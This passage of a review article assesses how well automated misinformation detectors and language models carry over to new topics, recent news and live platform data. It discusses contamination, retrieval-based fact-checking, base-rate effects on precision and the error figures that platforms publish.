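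Dell'Oglio and colleagues also had a program choose the examples. For each test text, it picked the six most similar texts from a pool of 2,000, with 200 from each dataset. Compared with random examples, this raised Qwen3's score from 0.87 to 0.97 on Cidii and Zephyr's from 0.81 to 0.92 on NDF, but lowered Llama 3's from 0.72 to 0.60 on PolitiFact. The pool included texts from the dataset under test, and the program probably often picked those. If so, the method would need some labelled texts on the new topic, as most of the successful adaptation methods do.

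### The opposite result on misinfo-general

Verhoeven and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the articles in misinfo-general and asked it whether each was reliable. It reached an MCC of 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% correct on a balanced sample with equal error rates for both classes. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 0.46 on articles from the years it was trained on and 0.33 on other years, so it outperformed Llama 3 even on the years outside its training data.

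Model size cannot explain the conflict, since a Llama 3 model of the same size scored 0.90 on Cidii. The labels explain part of it. In misinfo-general, an article takes its outlet's label, and many articles from disreputable outlets contain nothing visibly wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from outlets of different types and political leanings, and judged only 30 of them likely or almost certain to lack credibility. A model that correctly judged an article from a conspiracy site to be credible would be marked wrong. DeBERTa, by contrast, could learn from thousands of examples how such sites write.

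Prior knowledge probably explains much of the rest. Fact-checkers wrote at length about the Notre-Dame fire and COVID-19 cures, and a language model's general training data may include their verdicts. It is less likely to include a verdict on a routine political story from a small website. Verhoeven and colleagues also masked the publishers' names and gave the model only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each article.

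Newer models did better. Verhoeven and colleagues used a subset of 28,000 articles, with at most 120 from each publisher, to test two models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | MCC | F1, unreliable articles | F1, reliable articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

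The reasoning often mentioned publishers and people quoted in the article whose reputations the models already had information about. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore suspect that the scores overstate how well these models would do on unfamiliar material.

Computing time also matters to a platform that has to screen millions of posts. On one graphics processor, Llama 3 needed about 70 hours to label the whole collection, while training and testing a DeBERTa model took about 12.5.

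### Recall of old stories

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material or its answers. The texts in the ten datasets date from 2007 to 2021 and those in misinfo-general from 2017 to 2022, years before the release of Qwen3 or DeepSeek Reasoner. Many of these datasets are also free to download with their labels.

A model might have memorised a dataset entry and its label, in which case the test measures nothing useful. It might instead have learned from news reports that a story was a hoax. That knowledge helps a moderator recognise old hoaxes when they come back, but it doesn't help with new stories.

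Dell'Oglio and colleagues could not control for either kind of exposure. They argue that any effect was probably small, because scores fell when the prompt contained examples from other datasets. This is weak evidence, since misleading examples could also change a memorised answer. They recommend testing on texts published after a model's training cutoff and, where the training data are open, searching them for near-copies of test items.

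### Judging by language alone

Another way to remove prior knowledge is to tell the model not to use it. Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025), in *Too Good to Be True?*, collected 92 true news texts from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and 92 fake ones from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. They told four models from 2024 to ignore known facts and judge the texts only on coherence, argument, sensational language, use of sources and style.

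| Model | True texts recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 90% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | under 40% | about 68% |
| Mistral Large 2 | under 40% | under 77% |

All four models caught at least 94.6% of the fake texts, but three of them also labeled many true texts fake, so a platform using them would flag a large share of honest journalism. More detailed instructions, with definitions and examples of types of falsehood, made most results worse. Llama's accuracy fell to 79%, though GPT-4o's rose to 72%.

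Gambarra and colleagues conclude that performance was consistently low. The models did mark false passages poorly, and even Claude, the best at this, closely matched the human marking in only 38% of the partly false texts. But Llama scored 92.9% on the basic question of whether a text was true or fake, which does not fit that conclusion.

Llama's score is hard to interpret, though. The true texts came from major news organisations and the fakes from elsewhere, so a model could do well by recognising professional news style, as classifiers do on ISOT. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training also does not guarantee that it will. Gambarra and colleagues checked whether the models complied by reading the models' explanations for six texts per version of the instruction, but an explanation may not reveal everything that influenced the answer.

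### News from after the training data

Testing on recent events is a stronger safeguard. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took true paragraphs from financial news that Yahoo Finance published between 25 April and 15 December 2025 and had GPT-4.1 make small changes that made them misleading. Some edits altered a figure, for example by changing revenue growth of 8% to 28%. Others reversed a market movement, exaggerated an opinion or invented a cause. Financial experts and trained annotators checked the results, leaving 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs.

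Fourteen models then judged whether single paragraphs were true, without being able to look anything up. The best, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right 53.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released shortly before the first of these articles appeared, scored 52.7%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 45.7%, and its accuracy and MCC together imply that it gave the same answer to about four paragraphs in five. Solved examples helped a little, raising GPT-4.1 to 58.4% with two examples and GPT-5 Mini from 45.2% to 57.5% with eight.

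In another task, the models saw both versions of a paragraph and named the type of edit. GPT-5.2 was right 96.8% of the time. The task tests only whether a model can describe a difference between the versions, not whether it can tell which one is true.

Models fail on single paragraphs mostly because, like every text-only method, they can't tell from the wording whether a figure is correct. A sentence about 28% growth reads as naturally as one about 8%. But the models also tended to reject speculative statements, such as a forecast of a steep fall in Tesla's earnings, and to accept an invented McDonald's earnings story in the style of Reuters. A model may therefore treat polished newswire prose as a sign of truth even without training on a fake-news dataset.

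These results do not show how much of the success on older datasets came from recall, because the altered paragraphs are also much harder to spot than typical fake news. A better test would compare a model's accuracy on the same kind of fake news from before and after the end of its training data.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates when a model's training data ends, using 1,713 questions about events in the news. Nobody could have answered these questions reliably before the news media reported the events, so a model's answers should get worse for events after its training data ends. *LiveFact* (2026) applies up-to-date testing to fake news. It adds new material over time and supplies evidence in time slices, so that a model has only what was available at a given stage of a story.

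### A direction for falsehood inside the model

A language model may contain information about a claim's truth that does not appear in its answers. Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tried to read this information directly from eleven small models (270 million to 12 billion parameters) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families.

Barcelos and colleagues wrote each claim into two prompts that differed only in the answer at the end, "true" in one and "false" in the other. At every layer of its network, a model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called its internal state. They took the difference between the two lists and averaged it over many claims. This average is a direction in the space of internal states, which they call the falsehood direction. To classify a new claim, they measured how far its internal state lay along that direction and used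 a small additional network to convert the measurement into a label.

The method leaves the language model unchanged but does involve training on fact-checking data. Barcelos and colleagues used 200 labelled claims from each dataset to find the direction, choose the best layer and train the small network, then tested on 100 more. The datasets were LIAR, FACTors (claims from 39 fact-checking organisations) and AVeriTeC, which pairs real claims with evidence from the web.

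The method usually beat prompting on LIAR and FACTors, especially in small models. The score of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 0.57 to 0.79 on one of these datasets. The paper's table lists this gain under FACTors, but its text reports it for LIAR, where 0.79 would be higher than the scores of the trained classifiers described earlier. On AVeriTeC, the larger models did slightly better with prompts alone.

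The researchers then applied the direction from one dataset to claims from another. Accuracy on FACTors fell by up to 20% relative to the in-domain score when the direction came from AVeriTeC. Between FACTors and LIAR, the loss was 5% to 10%, a difference that chance could explain in a test of 100 claims. Barcelos and colleagues report that larger models tended to lose less, but their examples of the 20% loss are Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three largest models in the study.

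If the direction represented falsehood in general, the dataset it came from should not matter much. Barcelos and colleagues blame AVeriTeC, whose labels depend on evidence outside the claim and whose topics vary widely. This is plausible, but claims on social media have the same two properties.

### Looking up the evidence

Unlike a text-only model, a system with retrieval searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim. A language model or a trained classifier then decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or are insufficient to judge it. Updating the documents brings in new facts, so the model does not need to have learned them in training.

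*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well such systems carry over to new material. It reports results for nine models, including a random baseline, on four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact (biomedical claims written by experts), ClimateCheck (climate claims from social media) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims paired with Wikipedia passages).

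SANCTUARY, runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition based on AVeriTeC, had the best macro F1 on SciFact, at 0.70. On ClimateCheck it scored 0.31, slightly below random guessing. A logistic regression scored 0.59 there without being given any evidence, though it had the advantage of training on ClimateCheck's claims. Its score suggests that many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims. SANCTUARY had to meet the competition's limits on hardware and time, so stronger systems exist.

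Usmanova and colleagues ran the same language models with and without evidence to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the model. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in any of these tests. The table gives accuracy. Its last column uses evidence that human annotators had already matched to each claim, which shows what a perfect search would achieve.

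| Model and dataset | Claim alone | Retrieved evidence | Annotators' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 31.0% | 52.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AVeriTeC | 64.0% | 70.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AVeriTeC | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ClimateCheck | 52.6% | 28.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ClimateCheck | 53.9% | 34.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ClimateCheck | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% |

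Retrieved evidence improved both Llama models' results on AVeriTeC but made them much worse on ClimateCheck. It more than halved Opus 4.8's accuracy on AVeriTeC, a fall of 43 points. The Opus tests used only 63 and 55 claims, so the small differences on ClimateCheck mean little, but chance cannot explain the fall on AVeriTeC.

The instruction to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was insufficient may explain part of that fall. If the search returned irrelevant passages, a model following the instruction would often give that answer, and the test would count it as wrong whenever the dataset's label was "supported" or "refuted". Usmanova and colleagues report that this was the most common error for language models on informal or scientific material. Answering "not enough information" is less harmful than giving a false verdict, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

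Opus 4.8's score of 81.0% with no evidence is also hard to interpret. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, which the model may have read in training, and nearly 60% of the dataset's training claims are labeled "refuted". The score could reflect recall of those fact-checks, guessing the most common label, or sound judgment of the claims.

Domain shift reappears mainly in the search for evidence. Usmanova and colleagues measured the word overlap between each claim and its correct evidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.12 on ClimateFEVER and 0.05 on ClimateCheck, where posts full of slang and hashtags have to match formal scientific abstracts. For one joking post about disappearing ice caps, the search returned a paper on sea-surface temperature. Searching by meaning instead of shared words put many more of the relevant documents in the top five results on SciFact,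 but fewer on AVeriTeC.

The Llama models were 14 to 22 points more accurate on all four datasets when they received the annotators' evidence instead of retrieved evidence. The researchers conclude that search is the main bottleneck. Letting the model search again when it was unsure brought only part of the gain. It raised Opus 4.8 from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but did not help on ClimateCheck.

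Breaking news is harder, because the right document may not exist yet. Annotators could find evidence for the claims in these datasets because somebody had already investigated them. In the first hours of a story, a search may find nothing, or only other sites repeating the same rumour. A system that requires good evidence would then answer "not enough information" for most claims, when moderators most need a verdict. A system that gives a verdict anyway would rely on the wording of the claim or on what the model learned about similar events, and both can mislead when the new event differs from the old ones.

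## Evidence from live use

Researchers usually test fake-news detectors on datasets that are about half fake, but most posts on a live platform are honest. This difference alone can make most of a good classifier's alarms false.

### The arithmetic of rare fakes

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of real items that a classifier labels real. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity labels 10,000 posts.

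| | Half the posts are fake | 2% of the posts are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 5,000 | 200 |
| Real posts | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Fake posts labelled fake (90%) | 4,500 | 180 |
| Real posts labelled fake (10%) | 500 | 980 |
| Precision | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% | 180 / 1,160 = 15.5% |

The classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both columns. Its precision looks high on the balanced sample because half the posts are fake, so the hits far outnumber the false alarms. To reach 90% precision when 2% of posts are fake, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one real post in 490. At that rate, a test set with 500 real articles would produce about one false alarm, which is too few to measure the rate.

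Correcting the predictions for this label shift does not help much, because the corrected classifier would rate even flagged posts as probably real. The flag may still help reviewers choose which posts to check, since they would find one fake in every six or seven flagged posts, compared with one in fifty without the flag. If the platform demoted flagged posts automatically, it would demote more than five real posts for each fake one.

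In a study of 2016 election news by Bozarth and colleagues, the share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which website's ratings they used to define it. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 15.5% at the lowest share and 86% at the highest.

The best recent measurement is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Fact-checking organisations and university researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in four countries. Professional fact-checkers then judged 500 posts per platform and country, sampled in proportion to their views. About 1% of the sample on LinkedIn was false or misleading, compared with 15% on Facebook and 25% on TikTok. The classifier in the table would have a precision of about 8% on the LinkedIn sample and 75% on the TikTok one.

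These shares are probably higher than they would be across a whole feed. The sample covers only five sensitive topics, such as health and migration, and the researchers found most of the posts by searching for keywords. Half of those keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation.

### A pilot on 1.3 million websites

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) tried a classifier on live data in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*. It used 33 features of a website's domain name, security certificate and hosting rather than the text of its articles. These features are available before a site publishes anything. They trained the classifier on about 550 each of disinformation sites, news sites and other sites. On this balanced collection, the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, was 0.93 out of 1 for disinformation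 sites.

They then ran the classifier for five days on 1,326,151 websites. When they checked 100 of the sites it had labelled disinformation, its precision was 0.05.

The rarity of disinformation sites could explain all of this drop. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of 5% if about one website in 170 was a disinformation site. But Hounsel and colleagues suggest two other causes. Websites may have changed since the training data were collected, and the classifier may have learned an artefact, because only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active while all the news sites were. We can't tell which causes are responsible from precision alone.

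They still considered the classifier good enough to use, because a person could quickly discard the false alarms. The pilot found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

### What researchers test and what platforms need

Such live tests are rare. Xiao and Mayer's review *SoK* (2023, since updated) covers 248 papers on misinformation detection from 2009 to 2024 and codes the methods of 87 in detail. (Mayer also worked on the website pilot.) About 70% of the papers that reported performance claimed over 80% accuracy on at least one task. Fewer than 10% of the methods were tested on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% in real time. The few tested in real time did much worse there.

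The review also found that the tasks researchers study often differ from the ones platforms face. Every method for classifying whole articles relied on indirect signs of falsehood, such as style or sentiment. Of these papers, 42% trained and tested on the same story or topic, such as one election. A platform facing breaking news would not have labelled articles about it to train on. Many researchers said manual fact-checking was too slow, but only one method for checking single claims had a reported real-time test.

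Xiao and Mayer then repeated three influential studies, choosing the most cited ones whose code and data they could get:

- **News articles:** a neural network from 2021 that Nasir and colleagues had tested on ISOT and FA-KES.
- **Reddit accounts:** a 2022 system for finding accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Only one of its six features, a count of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, was consistently more than 60% accurate by itself.
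- **News websites:** a 2018 system that combined text with web traffic and other information. In 11 of 12 tests, it did about as well with text alone.

The article classifier, which scored 0.995 on ISOT, was the only one the researchers could also run on new data. They collected 100 Reuters and 100 *New York Times* articles from May 2023, treated them all as true, and gave the network excerpts of 100 to 300 words. It classified 73% of the Reuters excerpts and 67% of the *Times* excerpts as true. When the researchers made half of each set false by changing names, figures and verbs, accuracy on both sets fell to about 50%, much as in the earlier experiments with small edits.

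The test on unaltered articles is better evidence about live use. If 2% of articles were fake, a false-alarm rate of 27% would give the network a precision of only 7%, even if it caught every fake. The network also made these errors on articles from Reuters, which wrote all the real articles in ISOT. The short excerpts may have added to the errors.

The detailed error rates for the edited Reuters set are unreliable. They imply that the network rejected every unaltered article, although it had earlier accepted 73% of them.

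### Error rates that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, according to the European Commission. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) uses the share of automated actions that the company later reversed as its indicator of accuracy. From January to June 2025, that share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together.

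The 4.1% figure combines all kinds of violation, including spam and nudity. Meta says the rate covers only removed content, but its report lists fact-checked misinformation among the posts it demoted (showed to fewer people). The figure may therefore not include misinformation at all.

For Facebook posts alone, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. This gap could mean that the software handles Maltese worse, or that users of different languages differ in how often they appeal. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that successful appeals do not measure precision, because many people whose posts are wrongly blocked never complain. They also do not measure recall. The European Commission reported in 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. This rate is much higher than Meta's partly because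 it counts only appealed decisions.

Davy notes that platforms calculate precision and recall for internal use. Meta published its first worldwide precision figures in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be right because nearly all content stays up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats the 0.1% figure and adds that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives. None of these figures separates misinformation from other violations.

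TikTok's figures have the same limitation. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in its latest reporting period, 93.8% of them without human review, and later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate. The largest categories were regulated goods and mature content. TikTok also reports that it proactively removed more than 98% of videos violating its "Integrity and Authenticity" rules in the second half of 2025. That figure describes how TikTok found the videos, not how often its decisions were correct, and the rules cover more than misinformation.

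Platforms make at least some decisions about misinformation without human involvement. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details*, a record in the EU's public database, describes a platform that used automated tools both to identify a post as misinformation and to decide to restrict it. The record does not show whether the decision was correct.

### Copying a fact-checker's verdict

Facebook's figures on demoted posts come closest to separate results for misinformation. The first two columns below come from Meta's 2025 report, and the last two are calculated from it.

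| Reason for demotion | Posts demoted | Automated | Complaints per 100 demotions | Complaints upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation | 8,982,386 | 7,027,571 | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 496,991 | 496,991 | 17.4 | 56% |
| Violent and graphic content | 284,781 | 284,781 | 16.8 | 59% |
| Drugs | 167,246 | 167,246 | 17.8 | 52% |

Users complained much less often about misinformation demotions than about those in the other three categories, and their complaints rarely succeeded. The likely reason is that software made all the decisions in the other categories, whereas for misinformation it probably copies a fact-checker's verdict to other posts that repeat the same story. Meta uses matching technology to find identical or nearly identical copies of posts, links, images and videos that it has already identified.

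The low success rate does not prove accuracy, since Meta may be reluctant to overrule a fact-checker. The rates are also approximate, because some complaints concern earlier demotions. Still, matching avoids much of the domain shift problem, because the software only has to recognise a known story. It does nothing about a new story until somebody has checked it.

Meta also uses AI to choose posts for people to review, based on severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Before launching a new tool, the company runs it without letting it act on posts, and reviewers assess its decisions on current content. Research papers usually lack this kind of live test, but Meta's transparency report doesn't include the results.

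Meta's source of verdicts began to change in January 2025, when the company announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme with Community Notes. Users write these notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if people with different political views agree on it. In the EU, Meta continues to take independent fact-checkers' ratings into account and, according to its report for the second half of 2025, was still evaluating how the changes would apply there (Meta, 2026, covering Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp).

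In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation, considers notes an insufficient replacement for fact-checking and wants Meta to use both.

Meta reported that Community Notes had 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes after a year and a half in the United States. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about 0.04 notes per contributor and that the numbers do not measure effectiveness. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. If notes replace fact-checks and coverage stays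 this low, matching software will have fewer verdicts to copy and classifiers will have fewer labels to learn from.

Fact-checkers also use language models for narrower jobs. In Science Feedback's project, GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant posts, such as celebrity gossip and sports news, and people decided which of the remaining posts were false.

### Noise in live posts

Live posts also pose problems that curated articles mostly do not. A word-count classifier treats a misspelt word as a new word, so it can miss a term that it learned in training. If a classifier was trained on one language, a post that switches between languages may contain few words from its training data. A ten-word post provides little evidence for any classifier. A text classifier cannot process text inside an image unless other software extracts it first, possibly with errors.

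The closest measurements come from text that someone altered on purpose. Xiao and Mayer cite a study by Afroz and colleagues in which a classifier based on writing style was more than 80% accurate on ordinary texts but about 50% accurate when writers tried to evade it. Verhoeven and colleagues cite evidence that larger language models can be more fragile than smaller ones when someone rewrites a text to fool them without changing its meaning, and that training on altered texts can help. Accidental typos should do less damage than edits chosen to cause errors, so these results show how badly a classifier can fail but not how often it fails on ordinary posts.

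Much live misinformation is not mainly text. Science Feedback found that about a quarter of the misinformation in its TikTok sample and about a fifth on YouTube was AI-generated, including videos of AI avatars posing as doctors. A classifier that reads only captions could miss the false claims in such videos.

### Missing data and late labels

Outsiders can rarely test a classifier on live posts because platforms seldom share them. Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample of public posts, citing the Digital Services Act, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their programming interfaces, which took extra work to use. Academic data are also often unavailable. Xiao and Mayer looked for the data and code behind 50 papers on networks of accounts and found complete material for 14. They wrote to 27 authors about the rest, and nine replied.

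The other obstacle is getting labels. Fact-checkers may reach a verdict on breaking news only after most people have seen the posts, and they choose what to check, so many posts never get a verdict. This makes it hard to count the fakes that a classifier missed.

A random sample would solve the last problem, but it would take a lot of work. If 2% of posts are fake, fact-checkers have to judge about 5,000 random posts to find 100 fakes, which is barely enough to estimate recall to within several points. Science Feedback's fact-checkers judged about 12,000 posts in all, including about 2,000 from LinkedIn, of which about 20 were false.
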